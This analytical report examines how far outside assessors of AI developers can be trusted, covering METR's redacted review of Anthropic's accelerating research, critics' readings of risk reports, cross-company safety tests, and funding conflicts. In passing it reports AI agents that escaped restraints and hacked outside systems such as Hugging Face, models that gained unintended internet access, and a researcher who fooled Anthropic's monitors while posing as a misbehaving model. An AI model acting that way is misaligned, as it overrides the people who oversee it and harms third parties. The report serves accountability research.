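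Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that the company could revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with banks is weak here, since bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away. But METR has some informal power, because Anthropic has publicised the arrangement as proof of its accountability and expelling the evaluators would be embarrassing, especially soon after a critical report.

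### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR was already working at Anthropic when Amodei made his pledge. Its study ran from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models, mostly for data analysis. The study's terms were older than those for the six embedded evaluators and less favourable to METR, because they let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

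The public part of the evidence relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models had understated their ability, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

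METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the extra speed can be divided up that simply, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it was much less sure how progress on benchmarks translates into broader ability. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

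Access to internal data mattered to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress was unchanged apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. An independent critic without those scores could have suspected an acceleration but would have struggled to show it.

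Anthropic then cut a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The evidence METR said it could not describe included important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore follow the benchmark calculation but little of the evidence on whether the acceleration will continue. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

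METR wrote that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, and another competent team could have reached a different conclusion from the same documents. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but the ambiguity of the evidence is a reason for caution.

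METR also disclosed that, partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models' capabilities and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question. This supports Gyges's point about authority, because the company could narrow the review's scope. The disclosure was still valuable because it told readers which question went unanswered.

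The other problem was a possible conflict of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Theory predicts this kind of career incentive. A second reviewer is a sensible remedy, but is better at catching biased analysis than at noticing questions that nobody thought to ask.

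### What Anthropic had told the public

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this almost unchanged. METR could compare the statement with the report's private version.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

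The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2. But a reader who knew only that the figure was between 1 and 2 might reasonably have guessed 1.5, when the private estimate was at the very top of the range. The statement resembles a message in Crawford and Sobel's model, in which an interested party truthfully names a range but not where the true value falls within it. A reviewer who had seen only the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2.

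The vaguer statement also went uncorrected for almost twelve weeks, from Benzinga's article on August 14 to METR's review on November 5. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in nearly half a year.

In the same review, METR disputed whether Anthropic had reached the point where its own policy calls for more caution. METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

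On November 10, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models. The timing suggests the outside review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had plenty of internal evidence and might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

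### How much METR's record proves

METR's record suggests it can work closely with a company and still criticize it. It reported a miscounted survey answer, called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, objected to the wording about acceleration and questioned the company's position on its own threshold. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A finding that goes against an assessor's expectations is usually more convincing than one that confirms them.

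Some of these findings were less unwelcome to Anthropic than others. Rapid progress alarms people who worry about AI, but it may attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's estimate of the acceleration also supported an argument that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was already making. In September, he had called for the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building AI as his leading concern. The criticisms of the survey and the public wording are better evidence of independence, because Anthropic had little to gain from either.

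METR agreed that the risk was low in all four reviews, from October 2025, March 2026, May 2026 and November 2026. These approvals are not evidence that METR is either lenient or strict. If all the models were safe, the strict and lenient assessors from the earlier examples, who each approve 95% of safe models, would both have had about an 81% chance of approving all four. The two assessors differ only in how they treat unsafe models, and METR may not have reviewed one yet. Its criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning are therefore more informative about METR than its verdicts.

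Customers may also overestimate the breadth of the evidence if they count each METR publication as a separate assurance. Besides its reviews of risk reports, METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. One organisation produced all this work, often with information from the same company, so a blind spot at METR or a gap in what Anthropic disclosed could affect several publications at once.

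The more readers trust METR, the more they should rely on its interpretation of the hidden evidence. Suppose a reader would be 60% confident in a conclusion from the public evidence alone, and 90% confident if sure that METR had interpreted the hidden evidence well. If the reader is 80% sure of METR's interpretation, they should be 84% confident in the conclusion. If they are 50% sure, they should be 75% confident. METR's reputation thus partly substitutes for published evidence. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives readers a reason not to rely on reputation alone.

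### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted assessment. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that the letter gave the company until December 4 to provide it or explain each redaction.

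Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter the committee published, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She gave one general reason for all the redactions, that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that redacting it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

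The reason may be genuine. If AI is speeding up AI research, publishing the methods could help rivals move faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material the company would have released if safety had been its only concern. White's agreement with the conclusions does not settle this, because Anthropic would have no need to dispute findings it found acceptable.

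Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is hard to answer in principle, since Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR's staff. The company could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would be worse than METR at keeping technical secrets, and the politicians would probably need expert help to judge material that METR itself found ambiguous. An expert body such as the UK AI Security Institute could review it for them. The institute already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, and White's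 letter praises that partnership. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but the conclusions would no longer depend on METR's judgement alone.

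## Endorsements by critics, rivals and commentators

METR and Apollo needed a developer's cooperation for most of their work, but critics, rivals and commentators can usually publish without it. Readers trust these speakers mainly for their reputations. Calvert's argument about biased advisers implies that praise is most informative when it comes from someone inclined to withhold it. Its value also depends on what the speaker saw and what they stood to lose by giving it.

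### A critic reads a risk report

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026, using its public text. He expects AI that automates its own development to end in human extinction by default, and he had doubted that such reports would be useful. He wrote that he had been wrong and called the report a moderately positive update, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

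Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for its candour in disclosing failures that it could have kept quiet. For example, over almost a year it had run 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people without the classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. He was much harsher about safety. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz thought "very low" would be misleading and leaned towards "medium".

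Anthropic argued that it would probably notice if its models were misbehaving widely. Mowshowitz replied that in one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out, he said, only through a review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic also argued that it had dealt with eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objected that a company can prepare for the dangers it lists and still be unprepared for others.

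Reading the arguments made him less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger ones. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in a claim and thinks the company is equally likely to offer a strong argument or a weak one. If a strong argument would raise the reader's confidence to 94%, a weak one has to lower it to 86%. If a weak argument lowered it by less, the reader would expect to become more confident, on average, before reading anything.

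Mowshowitz could not check the redacted passages, or whether the failures Anthropic described were as representative as it claimed. He noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose its board, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. Although he is a critic of the race to build more powerful AI, he considers Anthropic more responsible than its rivals, so his praise for the company is less surprising than the same praise from someone who distrusts it. The praise also required little of him beyond admitting an error.

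Mowshowitz also depends on Anthropic because he uses its models to edit his posts. When a METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, though none as severe as those the company already knew about, he first took this as reassuring. He changed his mind after Claude Opus disagreed during editing. The model made him more critical of Anthropic in this case, but a critic who relies on a company's product for a second opinion should disclose it, as he did.

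Another commentator, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also noticed that Anthropic had become less confident that the risk from automated research was low, partly because its best tests could no longer distinguish between strong models. Both commentators worked from the same public document, so the second reading adds little to the first.

Other sceptics rejected specific claims. Mowshowitz quotes Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development. Scher praised Anthropic for disclosing that it had again accidentally trained models on transcripts of AI deception, but wrote that this level of organisational competence would not survive superintelligence. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, objected that under Anthropic's definition of misalignment, an AI could carelessly start other agents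 that caused harm and still not count as misaligned. Anyone can check this objection against public text, so it doesn't depend on Soares's reputation or on access to the company.

### Agreement about one threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, expert teams had used the model on difficult scientific problems, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

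Mowshowitz asked what number would have crossed the threshold, much as METR had asked OpenAI about its criteria for gpt-oss. He thought this model's modest improvement was unlikely to have crossed it, but he was not convinced that the method would catch a step change in advance. The two views are compatible. If each of ten successive models had a 3% chance of crossing the threshold unnoticed, a critic could reasonably accept each of the company's decisions, yet there would be a 26% chance that at least one was wrong.

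His agreement adds little independent evidence about Mythos 5.2, because he relied on results that Anthropic chose and reported. It mainly shows that an informed sceptic found no obvious flaw in the company's reasoning.

In the same post, Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, citing METR's estimate of the company's acceleration. Anthropic had said the day before that it had met its threshold, which partly supports him. Because he both agreed and disagreed with the company, counting him on only one side would be misleading.

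### Rivals test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public developer API. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so the tests could run.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) and an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half.

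| Tester | Subject | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Following a developer's instructions over a user's | Claude models did well, slightly beating o3 when the two conflicted |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Avoiding false statements | Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was low when they did answer |
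| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 with reasoning enabled and o4-mini did worse |
| Anthropic | Misaligned behaviour in general | No model was seriously misaligned; o3 did better than Opus 4 on most measures |
| Anthropic | Helping with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more readily, including with detailed instructions for making drugs |

A competitor has a reason to find fault, so its praise should count for more than a partner's. Anthropic rated a rival's model above its own on most measures, which could have lost it sales. OpenAI noticed that its automatic grader had made errors in one jailbreak scenario, and reported that Claude performed about as well as o3 after accounting for them, although it could have made Claude look worse by leaving the errors in.

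Some of the comparisons were still slanted in Claude's favor. OpenAI's staff had written those tests by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then replayed the same conversations with Claude. Claude's good results on them were partly to be expected, because nobody had searched for the attacks that would work best against it. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise.

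The companies also shared some interests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that OpenAI presented the exercise as showing how laboratories can work together, and that Anthropic wanted to help alignment testing mature. Both would benefit if the public and governments came to believe that the industry could check itself. Neither had much at stake in the findings, since all the models were already on the market. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so it could answer criticism of the older models by pointing to improvements in the new one.

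Reciprocity could weaken later rounds of testing between companies. Suppose each company gains 3 when it exposes a fault in the other's model and loses 5 when the other exposes a fault in its model. If both expose faults, each loses 2 overall, so both would do better by staying quiet. In a single exercise, each would still gain by exposing the other. If they expect to test each other every year, each has a reason to hold back so that the other will too. The 2025 results contain enough criticism to show that the companies did not just praise each other's models, but outsiders cannot tell what either chose not to test.

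### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent voice on AI risk, joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation that oversees OpenAI. He had worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the standard method of training language models from human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later grew. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

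In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. These figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

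He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Taken literally, this means his appointment should not change anyone's view of whether OpenAI's current models are safe.

The appointment could still make future models safer. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Someone who understands how training can go wrong may ask questions that other directors would miss, and he can now ask them before a release rather than complain afterwards as an outside critic. OpenAI also accepted a director who had publicly called its efforts inadequate, which a company seeking only reassurance would probably not have done.

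Others were less impressed by the appointment. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called it a very political signal and not a reassuring one. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) asked whether it strengthened OpenAI's commitment to safety or was more public relations. The timing gives these doubts some force, since Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) notes that OpenAI was under scrutiny after its agents had broken out of their restraints and entered outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge.

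The public may also lose a frank commentator. Directors have to keep much of what they learn confidential, and they usually settle disagreements in private. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, yet Сизов reports that he had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. Kolter may have been pressing OpenAI hard privately, but outsiders could not have known whether he was.

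Once a critic has joined a company, a public resignation is the clearest warning he can give. Suppose Christiano would resign over half of unsafe releases and no safe ones. If he stayed after a release, a reader who had been 80% confident that the model was safe could become 89% confident. But directors often stay to influence the next decision. If he would resign over only one in ten unsafe releases, his staying would raise the reader's confidence to just 82%.

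Jacob Coxon made the opposite choice, resigning from Anthropic the day before Christiano's announcement to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News. Giving up a job makes a warning more credible, because few people would do it for a concern they did not hold. But the warning becomes dated because the person loses access to new evidence, which a director continues to see but is less free to discuss.

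Readers can use Christiano's published estimates to watch for capture. If he later lowers them, he can explain what evidence changed his mind, and others can judge whether it justifies the change. Critics who join a developer without first recording their views leave no such baseline.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, moved to Anthropic after about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He later wrote of his work there that few readers would examine his team's reasoning in detail, but that it was important that they could. An employee can keep publishing such work, but readers then have to consider which conclusions the employer would prefer.

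### Early access and testimonials

A commentator who can use a model before its release can publish a detailed review on launch day, when interest is highest. The developer need not ask for anything in return, because the commentator knows that the developer decides whether to invite them again. This is a mild form of access dependence. It helps when commentators disclose their early access, as Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, did in his 2025 review of GPT-5.

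Developers also choose which testers to quote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes several waves of testimonials in Anthropic's launch material and says they still read as AI-written. If 50 people tested a model and only 15 liked it, the company would still have 15 favourable opinions to print. Testimonials would be much more informative if the company also published how many people tested the model and how many declined to praise it.

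Most early reviews are about what a model can do. Mowshowitz reports that Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This praise is not evidence that the model is safe, and greater ability can make a model more dangerous.

### Exit agreements, subpoenas and dismissals

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, even though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His criticism was unusually credible as a sign of what he believed because he had put so much money at risk to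 be free to make it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said the provision should never have existed and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

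Readers who don't know about such agreements will find silence far too reassuring. Suppose that twenty people leave an unsafe company and that each, if free to speak, has a 30% chance of criticising it in public. The chance that all twenty stay silent is less than 0.1%, so their silence would be strong evidence that the company was safe. If agreements prevent eighteen of them from speaking, the chance of complete silence rises to 49%.

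In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofit groups that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had served one at his home, and that it demanded private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. He called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had intervened in the lawsuit on Musk's side and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding it. That may justify questions about funding, but it is a weaker reason to ask for messages about a bill. Although the subpoena did not stop the bill, which became law that September, a small group may still hesitate to criticise a company that can impose large legal costs on it.

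OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote to Christiano's committee and two other oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had links to outside assessment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during an investigation of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo.

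CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers deny leaking to the press. They say that they followed the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was then still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation.

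Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the evidence, but the dismissals could make staff less open with assessors even if OpenAI was right. Employees who are unsure what they may say will tend to say less, and an assessor who hears of no problems then has weaker grounds for approval. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to honour Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, which could then cite the rule an employee had broken.

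### Selective quotation

Selective quotation can misrepresent even an independent, careful critic. In his post on Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz wrote, "I concur on the decision to not trigger the second biology threshold". Someone could quote those words accurately under a headline announcing that a leading critic agrees with Anthropic on safety, while omitting his doubts about the tests and his objection to the decision on automated research.

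The problem resembles shopping for opinions, except that the company chooses among one critic's statements instead of among several assessors. Suppose a critic examines six safety claims, and has an 80% chance of accepting each if the company's practices are sound and a 30% chance if they are not. If the reader picked one claim in advance and the critic accepted it, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.7, and the reader's confidence in the company would rise from 80% to 91%. But the critic would have an 88% chance of accepting at least one claim even if the practices were unsound, so if the company picks which acceptance to quote, the reader's confidence should rise only to about 82%.

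OpenAI's account of the 2025 cross-test contains a mild example. OpenAI wrote that "reasoning models like OpenAI o3" had shown robustness in Anthropic's tests, and called this "external validation" of its own results. Anthropic had found o3 the most robust, but o4-mini, another reasoning model, was among those that helped more readily with misuse. OpenAI acknowledged elsewhere in the post that Anthropic had found room for improvement on misuse, and it linked to Anthropic's full report, so readers could correct the impression.

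Critics can make this harder by stating a concession and its limits in the same sentence. Christiano did so when he wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's practices. But a company can benefit from a critic's name without quoting him. It can accurately announce that he sits on its safety committee and omit that he disclaimed any endorsement.

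## Who pays, staffs and hosts the assessors

Paul Christiano's place on OpenAI's safety committee is public, as are many less prominent links between AI developers and their assessors. Funding pages, conflict-of-interest policies, staff lists and investment announcements can show who might gain or lose from a harsh finding. They are evidence of an opportunity for bias, but not of actual bias. The public record is also incomplete. METR's confidentiality policy (METR, 2026), which has six levels from public to "internally siloed", covers its funding and its relationships with AI companies. The lack of a recorded tie therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

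### Where METR's money comes from

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous AI abilities, including about $17 million for METR. For comparison, METR (2025) estimated that it could make good use of about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

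METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors. The European contract gives METR a client that regulates developers, which may offset some of the pressure to please them. The British donation ties METR financially to the institute, though readers may count the two as separate assessors.

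METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This rule will matter more as those employees grow richer. Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. The rule blocks a gift from any of them, even one sent through an intermediary at their direction. As worded, it would not clearly block an unrestricted gift to a pooled fund whose managers then chose METR, and METR receives money from pooled funds.

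The rule does not mention investors either. METR's supporters include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. These ties are weaker than a fee, and Tallinn, who has funded work on the dangers of AI for many years, may want harsh findings more than kind ones. But people who profit from AI companies can help support an assessor that takes nothing from the companies.

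METR accepts free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens for testing a developer's own model are part of the cost of the test, and it would be odd for the developer to profit from being assessed by charging for them. Tokens for METR's other work are closer to income, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less. METR could settle much of the argument over how important the free tokens are by publishing the value of each kind and how much came from each company.

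### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges argued in a September 2026 post that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacked independence, staff and authority. The post came shortly after Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies, and a month before the terms of METR's access became public.

Gyges discusses METR's independence, starting with METR's own disclosure of its staff's social ties and of the research centre, Constellation, that it shares with some employees of AI companies. He adds that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR grew. Coefficient is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges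 writes that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient but recently received a grant from a RAND programme that Coefficient funds. He suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits that he cannot prove it.

A simpler explanation is that RAND already knew METR from their earlier work together on Canary and shared its interest in testing for dangerous abilities. For the chain to produce bias, Coefficient would also have to want kinder findings about Anthropic, and METR would have to know this and care, but nobody has shown either. Still, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, so Gyges is right that this is a small world where the same people keep meeting.

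Critics of METR disagree about which way its ties would bias it. Gyges expects it to be lenient with Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have singled out individuals at METR for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people consider advanced AI a grave danger. Donors and friends from that movement would presumably prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. A social tie can therefore pull an assessor towards a company and towards its critics at the same time, and knowing that the tie exists is not enough to tell which pull is stronger.

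Curi also reports a closer tie than any that Gyges describes. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. METR, which ran the investigation, replied that he joined after it ended. That timing means the investigator was not examining a spouse's organisation, but it leaves open whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment during the investigation, which would have mattered almost as much.

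METR's public record is the best evidence against the claim that it can't be independent. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and disputed the company's public account of its own acceleration. It also reported that a researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic in early 2026 had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort while playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Someone determined to flatter Anthropic could have led with that reassurance or left the result out.

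These findings rule out the crudest version of Gyges's case, that METR would say nothing that hurt its friends, but not a milder bias in what METR chooses to study or how much evidence it demands before it criticises. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would cost little compared with METR's budget and would help readers more than another general assurance. METR already promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, but it currently decides for itself what counts as a conflict.

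### Staff and authority

METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff, apart from its leadership, and six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Gyges, who puts METR's total staff at about 35, was too pessimistic in doubting that more than a few work directly on evaluations. Still, six outsiders cannot follow everything that Anthropic's thousands of employees do.

Auditors in other fields deal with limited staff by sampling. Suppose a company's safety policy applies to 1,000 decisions a year, and evaluators examine 60 of them chosen at random. If 50 of the 1,000 decisions broke the policy, the evaluators would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only five did, the chance would be about 27%. A small team can detect widespread carelessness this way but will probably miss a rare violation, which could be the most dangerous event of the year. The calculation also assumes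 that the evaluators sample from a complete list, and more staff would not help if the company kept the important decisions off it.

Gyges considers authority the least of his three objections, but it is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR does have contracts; its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), describes negotiating the agreements under which METR assessed four companies earlier that year. A contract can protect METR's right to publish what it has already learned, but it doesn't let METR force a company to change its behaviour. In its later study of Anthropic's research, METR could disclose the company's cuts but not reverse them.

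METR has not publicly claimed the authority that Gyges says it lacks. It rejected the title of auditor years before his post, and Cotra, writing for herself, cautioned against talk of "auditing" nine days after it. METR does not appear to have answered Gyges directly. These disclaimers weaken his harshest charge, that METR was complicit in a lie by letting the comparison with bank supervisors stand, although METR could have corrected the comparison at the time.

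He therefore makes a convincing case that METR could not act as a regulator, but a much weaker one that its reports are uninformative. Readers who use METR's reports to learn what is happening inside Anthropic can take its ties to the company into account, whereas a government that relied on METR to stop Anthropic from doing something would be relying on Anthropic itself.

Hosting deserves more attention than Gyges gave it. People who share an office, as METR's six evaluators now do with Anthropic's staff, make friends and overhear things they wouldn't find in any document. An assessor could keep much of the information its staff pick up this way, and limit the influence of those friendships, by rotating its staff and having colleagues who never enter the building review the conclusions.

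### Assessors that charge developers

Donations may never support as many assessors as the AI industry needs, and a rich company can easily afford to pay for its own tests. Apollo Research generally asks clients for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to develop into an established industry, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a client from that client's evaluation.

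These rules stop a developer from rewarding a particular verdict or making side payments, but they can't remove Apollo's interest, as an organization, in being hired again. A tester that earned 60% of its income from one developer might have to lay off staff if it lost that client, while one with ten equal clients could survive losing any of them. Readers would learn more about this pressure from the published share of income that came from the largest client than from a ban on success fees, since few assessors would accept such fees anyway.

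Apollo began as a nonprofit and is now a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors' money but whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The legal form matters because investors, unlike charitable donors, expect a return. Apollo bans investments from the organisations it tests, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. A venture capital fund that owns shares in both an assessor and a developer would create a less direct one.

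An assessor and the developer it tests can share an investor. Irregular, a security company that has tested models for OpenAI, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors including Sequoia Capital, which also owns shares in OpenAI. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a tester worth $500 million and 0.5% of a developer worth $500 billion, so its stakes are worth $100 million and $2.5 billion. If a harsh report lowered the developer's value by 1%, the fund would lose $25 million, a quarter of the value of its stake in the tester. The tester's founders would not share that loss, and the fund may never discuss a report with them, but it would have little financial reason to encourage harsh reports.

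A person's roles at two organizations can create a conflict of interest, just as funding can. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee that Christiano joined, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. If the committee relied on Gray Swan's work, Kolter would be judging his own company unless he stepped aside.

Accenture will collect fees for assessing Anthropic's Claude models while also earning money from customers who adopt them, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. The following month Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, the AI company that will now test Anthropic's models.

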